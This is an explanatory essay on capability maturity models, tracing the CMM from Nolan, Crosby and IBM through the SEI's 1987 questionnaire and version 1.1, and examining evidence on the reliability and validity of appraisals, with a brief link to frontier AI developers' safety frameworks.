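# Capability maturity models, from software engineering to responsible AI governance

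## What a maturity model is and what it claims

A capability maturity model is a scheme for rating how an organization works rather than what it produces. Its makers sort the practices they believe good organizations follow into ordered levels, usually five, from improvised work at the bottom to continuous improvement at the top. Trained assessors then determine which level an organization has reached. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense, gave the idea its standard form in the early 1990s with the Capability Maturity Model for software (CMM). It later merged the CMM with related models into Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which companies still use. Since 2021, researchers, companies and standards bodies have used the same form to score organizations on responsible AI, meaning an organization's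 policies and practices for trying to keep its AI systems fair, safe, private and accountable.

All these schemes assume that the quality of a product depends heavily on the quality of the process used to develop and maintain it, a premise that appears in the Software Engineering Institute's *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* (2010). If this is true, a buyer can learn something about a program before it is written by looking at how the supplier works now.

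### A team that fixes bugs

A team of eight programmers might maintain a payroll program for a few hundred customers and, at first, fix bugs from memory. When a customer phones with a complaint, whoever answers passes it to the colleague who knows that part of the code, who then fixes it. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) acknowledge in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* that organizations of this kind frequently deliver products that work, though often late and over budget. But their success depends on particular people. When the only programmer who understands the tax module leaves, tax complaints start to take weeks, and the manager could not have predicted this from the previous year's record.

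So the team writes a procedure. Someone logs every report and assigns it a severity and an owner. A second programmer checks the repair, and the owner closes the report only when the customer's problem is gone. A newcomer can follow these steps without knowing the history of the code.

After a year the log holds, say, 400 reports, and the team begins to analyze them. It traces 150 of them to tax tables typed in by hand, and replaces the typing with an automatic import. The team also uses the log to work out the usual repair time and the range around it, so the manager can tell a real slowdown from an ordinary bad week.

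In maturity models, the team's way of handling bugs is a process. Paulk and colleagues, borrowing from an engineering standard, define a process as "a sequence of steps performed for a given purpose". A practice is one activity that a model lists as part of doing the process well. Several practices in the current CMMI, as summarized by the consultancy The Process Group, closely fit the payroll team. At level 2 an organization follows an agreed approach to incidents, monitors each one until it is resolved, and keeps people informed of its status. At level 3 it also tracks incidents in a dedicated system and analyses selected ones to prevent more. A practice specifies what an organization does but largely not how, so a small team and a large one may satisfy the same practice in very different ways. Assessors therefore have to use judgement, which affects how closely their ratings agree.

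A process area, such as incident handling or project planning, is a group of related practices that assessors examine together. The CMM used the term "key process area", and the CMMI Institute, which now runs CMMI, uses "practice area" in its *CMMI Adoption Guidance*. A capability level is a rating for a single process, and a maturity level is a rating for a whole organization or unit. In the 2010 version of CMMI, capability levels ran from 0 to 3 and maturity levels from 1 to 5.

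In both the CMM and CMMI, an organization reaches a maturity level only if it satisfies every process area up to that level. The payroll company could handle bugs very well and still be at maturity level 1 because it plans its projects badly. A single number for the whole company can therefore hide how well it does the specific thing a customer cares about.

An appraisal is the formal examination that produces these ratings. According to the CMMI Institute, appraisers accept two kinds of evidence, which are roughly documents and other products of the work (artifacts) and statements from people in the organization (affirmations). At the payroll company, they would read the procedure, pull a sample of closed reports from the log, and interview some programmers. They turn their notes into findings, which the company can normally check before they become final. Under the 2011 method that the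 Institute describes, the resulting level stays valid for up to three years.

### Four claims behind every score

Suppose the payroll company now advertises itself as a level 3 organization. A customer who takes comfort from this accepts four claims at once:

1. The company really follows the practices.
2. Assessors can see reliably whether it does.
3. Following the practices makes the company's results more predictable.
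4. The results that improve are the ones this customer cares about.

El Emam and Goldenson (1999), in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, divide the premise into two parts: that adopting the practices improves performance, and that the rating accurately reflects how far an organization has adopted them. The finer division into four claims is useful because any one of them can be false while the other three are true. It also shows how quickly doubt accumulates, since a customer who is 80 per cent sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41 per cent sure of all four.

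A company can write a procedure and ignore it, or follow it only until a deadline approaches. Paulk and colleagues describe projects that abandon their planned procedures in a crisis and go back to coding and testing. Suppliers might also tailor their answers to get an artificially high result. Watts Humphrey, who led the SEI's early work on software process, addressed this concern in *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (1992). He replied that evaluators look at records as well as questionnaires, that well-run projects leave a trail of approvals and minutes which a weak organization cannot imitate, and that evaluators had quickly caught the few suppliers who tried. Records are useful evidence because a year of plausible bug reports is hard to fake. But Humphrey's count would not include any supplier who fooled the evaluators. In the evaluations he describes, the buyer also chose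 which projects to examine from a set that the bidder had submitted, so even genuine records might have come from the bidder's better teams.

**Whether assessors can see it.** Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent assessments of the same organization give the same score. El Emam and Goldenson set it out with the classical theory of tests, in which an observed rating X is the sum of a true rating T and a random error E:

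X = T + E

The true rating, T, is the average that an organization would get over many repeated assessments. Reliability is the variance of T across organizations divided by the variance of the observed ratings, X. It is 1 when ratings contain no random error and 0 when they vary only because of random error. If bidders' true ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points and the error has a standard deviation of 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Even with this fairly high reliability, the error in the gap between any two bidders has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (the square root of 1 + 1), so a one-point lead is rather weak evidence that the leading bidder's true rating is higher.

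One way to check reliability is to have independent assessors rate the same practices and see how far they agree. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (1996) examines this interrater agreement. But two appraisals may differ without either being wrong. Paulk and colleagues point out that one team may examine a whole division and another only a single product line within it.

Appraisal teams can also agree with one another and all be wrong. El Emam and Goldenson give the example of a car's fuel gauge that always reads five litres too high. Repeated readings match, but the driver still runs out of petrol. Appraisal teams would make the same kind of error if they all put the same excessive trust in tidy paperwork.

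Paulk and colleagues expect results to become more predictable as an organization matures, coming closer to their targets and varying less around them. They also expect the targets themselves to improve. If an organization plans to deliver ten projects of similar size on 1 May, then as it matures the average delivery date moves towards 1 May and the ten dates move closer together. Later, the organization can promise an earlier date. Similarly, the payroll team would become able to forecast its repair time and then shorten it.

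Predictive validity is the extent to which a score predicts the results it is meant to represent. *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) gives the premise behind that international standard, which is that higher process capability is associated with better project performance. Researchers test this by comparing scores with performance across many projects or organizations. A positive result would not establish that the practices caused the performance, since a rich and well-staffed company may find it easier both to follow procedures and to deliver on time. If the result is negative, El Emam and Goldenson note, the practices may be useless, or they may be useful and the ratings may measure them badly. They add that the difference does not matter in practice, because the practices and the ratings come as a package. That seems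 right for a buyer deciding whether to use the score, but anyone who hopes to repair the model needs to know whether the fault is in the practices or the ratings.

A practice that people follow might still not help, for at least two reasons. First, they can do it badly. According to a technology governance textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, an Australian publisher of open textbooks, an SEI model for handling security incidents measures only whether an organization performs an activity, not how well. Our second programmer may check every repair and miss most of the mistakes. Second, the work itself may be new. Paulk and colleagues concede that results vary more for unprecedented systems, because the technologies and applications are new, but they think mature management still catches problems earlier. Humphrey similarly separates capability from performance and lists "technology surprises"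 among the things that no process can eliminate.

The CMM promises better results on cost, schedule, functionality and quality, but these may not be the right results to measure. Suppose the payroll team cuts its average repair time from nine days to three. A hospital that uses the program may be pleased, but it most fears a single error that leaves 20,000 staff unpaid on the same morning. A log of 400 mostly minor complaints may contain no such error, and the team can get steadily better at fixing the complaints without making that error less likely.

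In the 2010 version of CMMI, the Software Engineering Institute leaves specific performance targets to the organization. At maturity level 4, the organization bases its quantitative objectives on the needs of customers, end users, the organization itself and the people who carry out the process, a list that does not include bystanders whom a failure might harm.

### Three uses of a score

How much weight the four claims must bear depends on who is using the score.

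Some organizations want a score to help them improve. In the assessments Humphrey describes, six to eight professionals from the organization work with one or two trained coaches and typically interview 50 or more people, most of them not managers. The results stay confidential and are used to develop an action plan. Staff have little reason to overstate the quality of their procedures here, and a fairly rough rating is enough because the organization mainly needs a sensibly ordered list of weaknesses.

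Other users want to choose a supplier. An outside team visits each bidder and works more like an auditor, and the bidder is trying to win a contract. Humphrey estimated that preparing and making each visit would take a team at least two weeks. The buyer needs to compare ratings across companies, so the ratings must be far more reliable. It also needs the practices on a bidder's current projects to carry over to a project that does not yet exist. In Humphrey's account, the findings go into a risk profile that buyers use alongside their traditional criteria. Humphrey also saw a benefit beyond the individual contract, because suppliers will not keep paying for improvement unless their customers recognize and value it.

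The remaining use is to reassure outsiders. The CMMI Institute tells organizations that they can publish their appraisal results to show customers and business partners that their processes are sound. These outsiders are less able to judge the results than a buyer with its own evaluation team, because they did not choose which parts of the organization the appraisers examined and the full appraisal record remains protected. The organization may also come to want the level more than the improvement. The Institute warns that organizations benefit from reaching a level only when they aim at shared business objectives rather than the level itself.

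### Why the question arises for frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many researchers and some of the developers think these models could pose catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties or loss of control over AI systems. Several developers have therefore published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting severe risks from their models, for instance by testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards before release. Outsiders can read a framework, but they cannot easily see whether staff follow it, and they cannot reasonably wait for catastrophes to find out whether it works. The US Air Force had a similar problem in 1986, when it asked the SEI for a consistent way to identify the most capable software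 contractors before awarding them work, although it could later count late deliveries and defects.

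## How the Capability Maturity Model was built, 1973 to 1993

When the Air Force made that request, the idea of sorting organizations into stages was already more than ten years old. In 1973, Richard Nolan, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed that companies pass through recognizable stages in how they manage their computers. Cusick (2019), in *A Survey of Maturity Models from Nolon to DevOps and Their Applications*, treats this as the first maturity model in all but name. Nolan's 1973 paper had four stages, and the six-stage table that Cusick dates to 1973 seems to come from a 1979 article. In the six-stage version, managers first let computing grow with spare money and little control, then tighten control to contain the growth. They repeat this loosening and tightening with the company's data, and finally balance supply against demand. Nolan was describing how companies tend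 to develop rather than grading them, and scholars later argued over whether companies do develop this way.

The idea of grading came from Philip Crosby, a quality specialist known for the slogan "zero defects". His book *Quality is Free* (1979) has a grid whose five columns are stages: uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. Its six rows cover topics such as what managers understand about quality, how staff handle problems, and what quality costs. In the row on problem handling, staff at the first stage fight problems as they occur, with "lots of yelling and accusations", while staff at the fifth prevent nearly all of them.

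The row on cost gives two figures for each stage: what the company reports spending on preventing, finding and fixing defects, and what it actually spends. A first-stage company does not know its cost, which is 20 per cent of sales. At the second stage it reports 3 per cent but spends 18, and at the third it reports 8 but spends 12. The two figures match only at the fifth stage, at 2.5 per cent. A company moving from the second stage to the third would therefore report a higher cost even as its actual cost fell, because it had started to count properly. The figures are suspiciously tidy and seem to rest on Crosby's experience rather than on a survey.

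In the early 1980s IBM, where Watts Humphrey then worked, began assessing its own development laboratories. According to Humphrey, an IBM quality group combined these assessments with Crosby's stages. Ron Radice and three colleagues, working under Humphrey's direction, published the resulting framework in 1985. Its five stages, as Cusick lists them, were traditional, awareness, knowledge, skill and wisdom, and integrated management system. Like Crosby's, most of these names describe what people know. Humphrey took the framework to the SEI in 1986 and turned the stages into maturity levels, which describe the state of the work process instead.

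### What the Air Force wanted to know

The US Department of Defense had worried about software for some years. A task force reviewed the problem in 1982, and the department set up the SEI in December 1984 as one of several responses. Humphrey cites an unpublished review of 17 major defence software contracts, none of which finished on time. The average schedule was 28 months, and the average overrun was 20 months. One four-year project took seven years to deliver.

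An Air Force official had little basis for choosing between bidders, since every bidder could promise to be on time. Druffel (2017) writes in *A Technical History of the SEI* that by 1986 people generally realized that certain practices, such as planning and tracking projects and controlling changes, produced working software more consistently. But relatively few practitioners could recognize these practices, and companies had mostly not written them down.

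Accounts differ slightly on whether the framework or the government's request came first. Paulk and colleagues present the framework as a response to the request. According to Druffel, the SEI had already recruited a retiring IBM executive, evidently Humphrey, and begun work on a framework for managing software development when the Air Force asked it for a study of best practices. If Druffel is right, the levels were first a tool for managers and only later one for buyers, which might help explain why the SEI always wanted them to serve both.

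The SEI worked with MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. The joint team could draw on a method of evaluating contractors for projects that relied heavily on software, which Phil Babel and his associates at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base had already developed.

### The 1987 questionnaire

The five levels first appeared in June 1987 in a short paper, *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987), which reports preliminary tests on some 35 projects in ten organizations. The questionnaire followed in September, in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987). It has 101 yes-or-no questions, 85 on the organization and its process and 16 on its tools, and "yes" is always the desirable answer. Typical questions are whether a formal procedure exists for estimating the size of a program, and whether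 the organization gathers statistics on errors in code.

A trained team visited each bidder for at least three working days, went through the questions with people from several projects, and then asked for evidence. If a contractor claimed to have a certain group or procedure, the team could ask for the names of the group's members and the minutes of its recent meetings, or for the procedure document and its revision history. The same team visited all the bidders to keep its interpretation of the questions consistent.

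Each of the 85 process questions belongs to one level: 33 to level 2, 32 to level 3, 16 to level 4 and only 4 to level 5. Asterisks mark the more important ones. The scoring then went as follows:

1. A project reached level 2 if it had "yes" answers to at least 80 per cent of the level 2 questions and at least 90 per cent of those with an asterisk. Otherwise it was at level 1.
2. For level 3, the team pooled the questions for levels 2 and 3 and applied the same two pass marks to the pool. It repeated this for levels 4 and 5, adding one level's questions each time and stopping at the first failure.
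3. The organization's level was the average of the levels of its projects.

At level 2, a project could therefore miss up to six questions, but only one of the 12 important ones marked with asterisks. Because the scoring pooled the level 5 answers with the many from lower levels, a project that answered "yes" to everything below level 5 could answer "no" to three of the four level 5 questions and still reach level 5.

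The pass marks were not based on evidence. In a footnote, Humphrey and colleagues describe them as "arbitrarily established" for consistency and objectivity, and elsewhere they call the numerical evaluation relatively simplistic. They also left staff experience out of the score and put it in a separate list of nine questions, although they thought it significantly and directly affected a project's cost. They intended officials to learn more from a bidder's particular strengths and weaknesses than from the score.

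Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1991) complain in *Capability Maturity Model for Software* that people too often took the questionnaire for "the model". The questionnaire was also little help to a company that had answered "no" and wanted to know what to do next. So the SEI wrote out the practices and published them in August 1991 as version 1.0 of the CMM. About 200 software professionals discussed it at a workshop in April 1992, and version 1.1 followed in February 1993. Many of the changes made the practices easier to carry out, according to *The Impact of Evolving the Capability Maturity Model to Version 1.1* (1994). For example, quality assurance staff now had to check work "objectively" instead of "independently".

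### The levels in version 1.1

The CMM has 18 key process areas, each of which belongs to a single level. Level 1 has none, because an organization is at level 1 until it satisfies level 2.

| Level | Key process areas | What the organization should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | None | Succeed when it has the right people |
| 2. Repeatable | Requirements management; project planning; project tracking and oversight; subcontract management; quality assurance; configuration management | Repeat earlier successes on similar projects |
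| 3. Defined | Process focus and process definition, both for the whole organization; peer reviews; training program; product engineering; intergroup coordination; integrated software management | Run every project on a version of one standard process |
| 4. Managed | Quantitative process management; software quality management | Predict results within measured limits |
| 5. Optimizing | Defect prevention; technology change management; process change management | Find and remove the causes of defects, and test whether changes help |

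Level 2 is about managing single projects. The project and its customer agree on what the software must do. Managers estimate the work from past results, compare progress with the plan, and supervise subcontractors. Quality assurance staff check that people follow the project's standards, and configuration management tracks which version of each file is current and who may change it. Two projects in the same company can do all this differently. Level 2's weakness is its reliance on experience of similar work. Humphrey gives the example of a group that has built compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, and is then told to write a control program. He expects the group to have serious problems because its intuitions no longer apply.

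At level 3, the organization writes down a standard process for management and engineering across all its projects, and each project adapts it to its own needs. A permanent process group maintains the standard. Humphrey thought this group should be about 1 to 2 per cent the size of the development staff, and that a group of fewer than four people was unlikely to be fully effective. Level 3 also includes peer reviews, in which programmers examine one another's work before testing. Humphrey's rule of thumb was that finding and fixing a bug takes one to four working hours with an inspection and 15 to 20 with testing, though he admitted that little data had been published on this.

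At level 4 the organization measures its process and products and sets numerical goals for both. At level 5 it uses the measurements to change the process. Teams analyze defects to find their causes, and the organization tries new tools and methods on a small scale before adopting them.

Each key process area has between two and four goals, 52 in all. Under the goals come the key practices, which Paulk and colleagues group under five headings that they call common features:

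- **Commitment to perform:** the organization has a policy, and senior managers support it.
- **Ability to perform:** people have the money, training and structure that the work needs.
- **Activities performed:** people make the plans, follow the procedures and correct what goes wrong.
- **Measurement and analysis:** someone measures how the activities are going.
- **Verifying implementation:** managers and quality assurance staff check that people follow the process.

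Only the third heading describes the work itself. The other four are meant to keep that work going after the people who set it up have left, which Paulk and colleagues call institutionalization. For example, one goal of project planning is to document estimates for use in planning and tracking the project. A key practice under "activities performed" is to estimate the software's size by a documented procedure, which might involve past data, written assumptions and a review. Without such a procedure, two planners can make quite different assumptions about size without ever realizing it.

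### Why the levels come in this order

The reasoning behind the order comes from manufacturing. In 1924 Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories introduced the control chart, a graph of a measurement over time with limits above and below its average, usually three standard deviations away. As long as results stay within the limits, the process is under statistical control, which means the results vary within a range that managers can predict. W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran developed Shewhart's ideas and taught them to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War.

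Suppose the payroll team's repair time averages 5 days in a normal week, with a standard deviation of half a day. The limits are then 3.5 and 6.5 days. A week at 6 days needs no explanation, but a week at 8 days does, and the manager may discover that the tax specialist was ill. The illness is a special cause, meaning something outside the normal running of the process. Dealing with it only brings the team back to 5 days. To get down to 4, the team has to change the procedure itself to remove some of the common causes, which are the sources of delay that affect every week. Level 4 of the CMM is mainly about controlling special causes, and level 5 is mainly about reducing common causes.

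Humphrey states that once a process is under statistical control, only a change in the process will give consistently better results, and that until it is under control, "no progress is possible".

Improvement (level 5) needs a process that is already stable (level 4), because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change has helped. Suppose a company's projects average 6 errors per thousand lines of code, with a standard deviation of 3, and the next ten projects after a change in method average 5. The standard error of the new average is about 0.95 (3 divided by the square root of 10), so the improvement of 1 could easily be luck. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.16, and the same improvement would be unmistakable. Paulk and colleagues warn that without this stability, decisions about the process "can degenerate into religious wars".

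Measurement (level 4) in turn needs a defined process (level 3), because otherwise numbers from different projects are not comparable. Humphrey's example is lines of code per month of work. Counting all the code in a modified program, rather than only the new and changed lines, can alter the figure by a factor of ten. Converting the lines to their equivalent in a more basic language can alter it by a factor of seven, and so can the choice of whose working time to count. Together, these choices could make the figures for two equally productive projects differ by a factor of 490.

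Finally, a defined process (level 3) needs basic project management (level 2). Paulk and colleagues argue that managers facing an impossible deadline will sacrifice careful engineering to meet it. A company may have an excellent procedure for reviewing code, but if it promises software in half the time required, it will drop the reviews first. Humphrey therefore judges an organization by what it does in a crisis. In his view, an appropriate process must be used even then, and an inappropriate one should not be used at all.

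The two upper steps are largely matters of statistics and definition, and they seem hard to dispute for anyone who wants to manage by numbers. The lowest step is a claim about how managers behave under pressure, and it rests on the experience of the people who built the model. Humphrey's "no progress" is certainly too strong. Paulk and colleagues accept that an organization at level 1 may benefit from peer reviews or from trying out new technologies, and they note that one common recommendation for reaching level 2 is to set up a process group, which belongs to level 3. They make only the narrower claim that these practices cannot reach their full potential without the lower levels and will fail under stress, when the organization needs them most.

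It is also unclear whether factory methods suit software, since a factory makes the same thing many times and each program is a new design. Paulk and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They describe levels 4 and 5 as "relatively unknown territory", which they defined by analogy with other industries and from the few software examples available. The SEI's data from 1987 to 1991, reported by Humphrey, cover 59 sites, none of them at level 4 or 5, and most of the projects were at level 1. The lower levels thus summarized a good deal of experience, but levels 4 and 5 were closer to a forecast. Few companies could check that forecast soon, because Paulk and colleagues expected the move from level 1 to level 2 to take several years and each later move about two.

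### A contractor with one weakness

Version 1.1 uses an all-or-nothing gating rule instead of pass marks. Under this rule, bad planning alone could keep the payroll company at level 1. The rule also applies within each key process area, which an organization satisfies only if it meets every goal.

A contractor could satisfy all 13 areas at levels 2 and 3 except configuration management. If programmers on several projects can alter finished code without approval, the contractor fails the goal that "changes to identified software work products are controlled". It would meet the other 36 of the 37 goals at levels 2 and 3, but its maturity level would be 1, the same as that of a company with no procedures, because configuration management is a level 2 area. If its one failure were in peer reviews, a level 3 area, it would be at level 2.

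The 1987 scoring can give the same contractor the same result, but for a different reason. Two of the important level 2 questions, which are marked with asterisks, are whether each project has a configuration control function and whether a mechanism exists for controlling changes to code. If the contractor answers "no" to both and "yes" to everything else, it has "yes" answers to 31 of the 33 level 2 questions, or 94 per cent, but to only 10 of the 12 important ones, or 83 per cent, so it stays at level 1. With just one "no" it would have 11 of the 12, or 92 per cent, and would pass both level 2 and level 3.

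The reason for the severity is that if anyone can change the code after it has been reviewed and tested, the customer may receive something different from what the reviewers and testers approved. Humphrey argues more generally that neglecting one key area can largely cancel the gains from the others. Some areas also depend directly on one another. Requirements management, for instance, relies on the change control that configuration management provides, so a real contractor with this weakness would probably have trouble elsewhere too.

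The rule puts great weight on a single judgement. In the CMM, an area can have weaknesses and still pass, provided that none is a major problem that prevents the organization from meeting a goal. A team that saw the uncontrolled changes as a major problem would rate the contractor at level 1, while a team that saw them as a lapse on a few projects would rate it at level 3, even if the two teams agreed about everything else. The most useful result is therefore often the profile that the team draws up alongside the level, which shows which areas the organization satisfied. A buyer could see from the profile that this contractor had one serious fault and was otherwise well run.

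### Assessment and evaluation

The SEI developed two methods for applying the model, the software process assessment for self-improvement and the Software Capability Evaluation for awarding and monitoring contracts. In 1987 the SEI still used "assessment" for both. In both methods, a trained team has people at the site fill in a questionnaire, looks through the answers for areas to explore, and then visits to hold interviews and read documents. The team then produces a list of findings and a profile of the key process areas. Paulk and colleagues say, however, that training in one method does not prepare a team for the other.

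If our contractor asks for an assessment, it signs an agreement that commits its senior managers to take part and to act on the recommendations. The assessment team spends five days on site. It talks to project leaders on the first day and to working programmers on the second, and then drafts its findings. It checks the draft with the project leaders on the third day, rehearses the presentation on the fourth, and presents the results to senior managers and everyone who took part on the fifth. Configuration management would be near the top of the list of findings. The contractor would spend the next three to nine months writing an action plan, and should assess itself again after about 18 months.

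According to Humphrey, the evaluation team considers how likely it is that the bidder's proposed process will meet the needs of the purchase, that the bidder will install it, and that the bidder will carry it out effectively. The uncontrolled changes would count as a risk on all three, but they would not automatically rule the contractor out. Humphrey and colleagues suggested that buyers consider a bidder's improvement plans as well as its current capability and, where the plans mattered to the purchase, write them into the contract. Because each evaluation was expensive for both sides, Humphrey advised using the method only for large or critical systems, and only on bidders already in serious contention.

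In 1987, Humphrey warned managers not to use process data to compare projects or individuals, because few people can be relied on to report honestly on their own performance, and the data would deteriorate. He was writing about measurements inside a company, but a bidder who stands to lose a contract has a similar incentive to misreport. By 1991, the evaluations were in dispute.

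## Whether the ratings could be trusted, 1991 to 2005

In July 1991, *IEEE Software* published an attack on the contract evaluations, followed by a reply from the SEI. In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) examined how evaluators turned answers into grades and concluded that the system was so flawed that the SEI should abandon it rather than modify it. For companies' self-assessments, they proposed a smaller change, a structured and preferably graphical way of recording how the organization already worked.

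Their main objection was statistical. A bidder's level came from 85 yes-or-no answers, which the two critics later called an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could keep a firm out of federal contracts. The pass marks made this worse, because under the 1987 rules a project could miss only one of the 12 important questions at level 2. Suppose a project deserves a "yes" on all 12, but each answer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, perhaps because someone misreads the question. About one in eight such projects would get two or more wrong answers and end up at level 1. If the chance of an error is 10 per cent, about one in three would.

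According to *Comments on 'a critical look'* (Humphrey and Curtis, 1991), the critics also thought the grades were unfair and too narrow a basis for judging a firm. The SEI replied that it told evaluators not to base their recommendations on the grade. Humphrey and Curtis grouped what they saw as the critics' other mistakes under six headings, including the purpose of the evaluations, the statistics and the coverage of technology.

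This reply largely answers the charge of narrowness, provided that buyers do as the SEI asked, but it does much less to defend the grade itself. If officials should not rely on the number, the critics were right that it could not be trusted very far. Yet officials came to rely on it. In June 1993 the Air Force became the first service to require capability evaluations for certain software-intensive projects, as Raguindin (1994) notes in *Selecting a Software Capability Evaluation for Weapons Acquisition*. In 1999 a Defense Department memo, which the CMMI Institute calls the "Gansler Memo", made full compliance with level 3 the minimum goal for contractors on the largest programs. A bidder below level 3 could still win, but only with a plan to fix its deficiencies.

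The complaint about 85 questions lost much of its force once the SEI published the CMM and trained lead appraisers to check what companies really did. Jesse Martak, who had run a development group at Westinghouse's defence business, told Koch (2004) for *Bursting the CMM Hype*, an investigation in *CIO* magazine, that the old questionnaire had been easy to cram for but a company could not fake its way past a good lead appraiser. The critics Bollinger and McGowan also softened their position in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations: An Update* (2009), accepting CMMI as the best available set of necessary, though not sufficient, constraints on truly important software. However, appraisers still reduced many judgements to one number.

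### Whether the answers hang together

Humphrey and Curtis also offered a figure in the questionnaire's defence. They put its internal consistency at 0.9 for the questions on levels 2 and 3, without describing the study behind it. Internal consistency is the extent to which answers to different questions rise and fall together from one organization to the next. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

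α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total score)

Here N is the number of questions. If the answers are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the questions' variances, and alpha is 0. If the answers tend to rise and fall together, the total varies more than that and alpha rises towards 1. El Emam and Goldenson give an example with five questions whose variances add up to 15.81 and whose total has a variance of 53.95, so alpha is 1.25 × (1 − 0.293), or 0.88. By a convention borrowed from psychology, a score used for important decisions should have an alpha of at least 0.9.

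Ten years after the questionnaire appeared, Fusaro, El Emam and Smith published the first proper check of it, *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire*. They used answers from two groups of experienced software maintainers who had rated their own departments. Alpha was 0.84 for the 40 people who answered 25 of the questions and 0.92 for the 39 who answered 56. Alpha generally rises with the number of questions, and both results project to about 0.94 for all 85 questions.

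An alpha of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because with 85 questions it requires an average correlation between questions of only about 0.16. No assessor checked the answers, so respondents who thought well of their employer might have said "yes" throughout, which would also raise alpha. The figure does suggest that the questions were not a random collection, but a bidder could not tell from it whether a second team would have reached the same level.

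### One kind of maturity or several

Alpha is based on the assumption that all the questions measure one thing. Giving a company a single maturity level seems to require the same assumption, although a company could manage projects well but train people poorly. Several researchers tested the assumption with factor analysis and related methods, which look for groups of measures that vary together.

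The early results did not fit a neat pattern. Bill Curtis, using questionnaires from three organizations, found separate dimensions for areas such as planning, quality assurance and configuration management. El Emam and Goldenson analysed data that Bradford Clark had collected from 50 organizations and found groups that mixed areas from different CMM levels. Peer reviews and process definition, from level 3, fell into the same group as project planning and tracking, from level 2. Requirements management, also from level 2, fell into a group with product engineering, from level 3.

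*The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) used much better data, the results of 676 full assessments that lead assessors reported to the SEI between January 2000 and April 2002. The key process areas fell into three dimensions, one for level 2, one for level 3, and one for levels 4 and 5 combined, each with an alpha above 0.9. This supports the distinction between levels 2 and 3 but gives little reason to treat levels 4 and 5 as different kinds of achievement.

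The result may be so neat partly because of how companies prepare. Of the 408 organizations whose assessments covered both level 2 and level 3, 288 reached level 3 or higher, so they had passed every applicable area at both levels. A company that wants level 3 presumably works on all the level 3 areas at once and calls in the assessors when it expects to pass. The areas would then pass together even if they were largely unrelated in ordinary work. Jung and Goldenson warn that the organizations were a self-selected sample, so the findings do not extend beyond them. Data on level 5 are especially sparse, since only 78 assessments covered the level 5 areas and 52 of those ended at level 5.

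For a buyer, a "level 3" rating therefore combines at least two measures: how well the company runs individual projects and how far it has standardized them.

### Two groups with the same evidence

The best evidence on whether assessors agree comes from the trials of SPICE, the project that developed the international standard ISO/IEC 15504. Researchers split an assessment team into two groups, which attended the same interviews and read the same documents. Each group then rated the processes separately on a four-point scale, which in the later trials ran from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". Two groups will sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which removes chance agreement:

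κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) reports two early trials. The groups agreed on 77 per cent of ratings for a software design process, with a kappa of 0.59, and on 78 per cent for a quality management process in another organization, with a kappa of 0.70. The second kappa is higher because chance would have produced only about 27 per cent agreement in that trial, compared with about 44 per cent in the first. Further analysis found less agreement on the higher capability levels.

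By 1999, El Emam and Goldenson had enough trials to report a distribution of kappas. A quarter were at or below 0.44, half were at or below 0.62, and a quarter were above 0.78. On a scale that researchers use for doctors' diagnoses, anything under 0.40 is poor and anything over 0.75 is excellent, so most of the ratings showed respectable agreement.

Ratings would agree less in a real contest between bidders than they did in these studies, because two separate teams would choose their own interviewees and ask their own questions. El Emam and Goldenson acknowledge that the trials tested how assessors rated evidence, not how they collected it. The trials also covered only single processes, under a different standard. Fusaro and colleagues knew of no published study of agreement between assessors using the SEI's own methods.

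Under the gating rule, a disagreement about one area can be enough to change the maturity level. If two teams have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each of the 13 areas at levels 2 and 3, and the areas are independent, they will agree on all 13 only about half the time. David Card reported in 1992 that different teams had reached inconsistent results for the same organization. Defenders replied, much as Paulk and colleagues did, that the teams had often examined different parts of the organization, but this explanation does not help a buyer who sees only the level.

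In the first SPICE trials, nine of 34 assessors and 10 of 27 respondents from the assessed organizations agreed that the results depended too much on the team's expertise and judgement. When 26 experienced assessors ranked the influences on reliability in 1996, 24 gave high importance to the lead assessor's experience and only three to whether the assessors came from inside or outside the company. Yet in some trials, internal and external assessors had differed systematically, with one group giving higher ratings than the other. The assessors may have been right about reliability, which concerns random error, but overlooked a bias that would matter a great deal to a buyer.

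### When contracts depended on the number

The trials measured disagreement between assessors who had little reason to cheat. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell and Saiedian, 2000) reported that when a result mattered to contractors, some were deliberately vague, some offered unsuitable projects as samples, and some coached their staff. One appraiser told Koch about a company where managers had coached every developer, so he had to start naming his interviewees just before each interview. He thought the company would have earned its level without the coaching.

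By 2004 more money depended on the ratings. Many US government agencies insisted on level 3, and American and European companies used level 5 to shorten their lists of unfamiliar outsourcing firms, especially in India. Koch found problems at each stage between the assessment and the customer.

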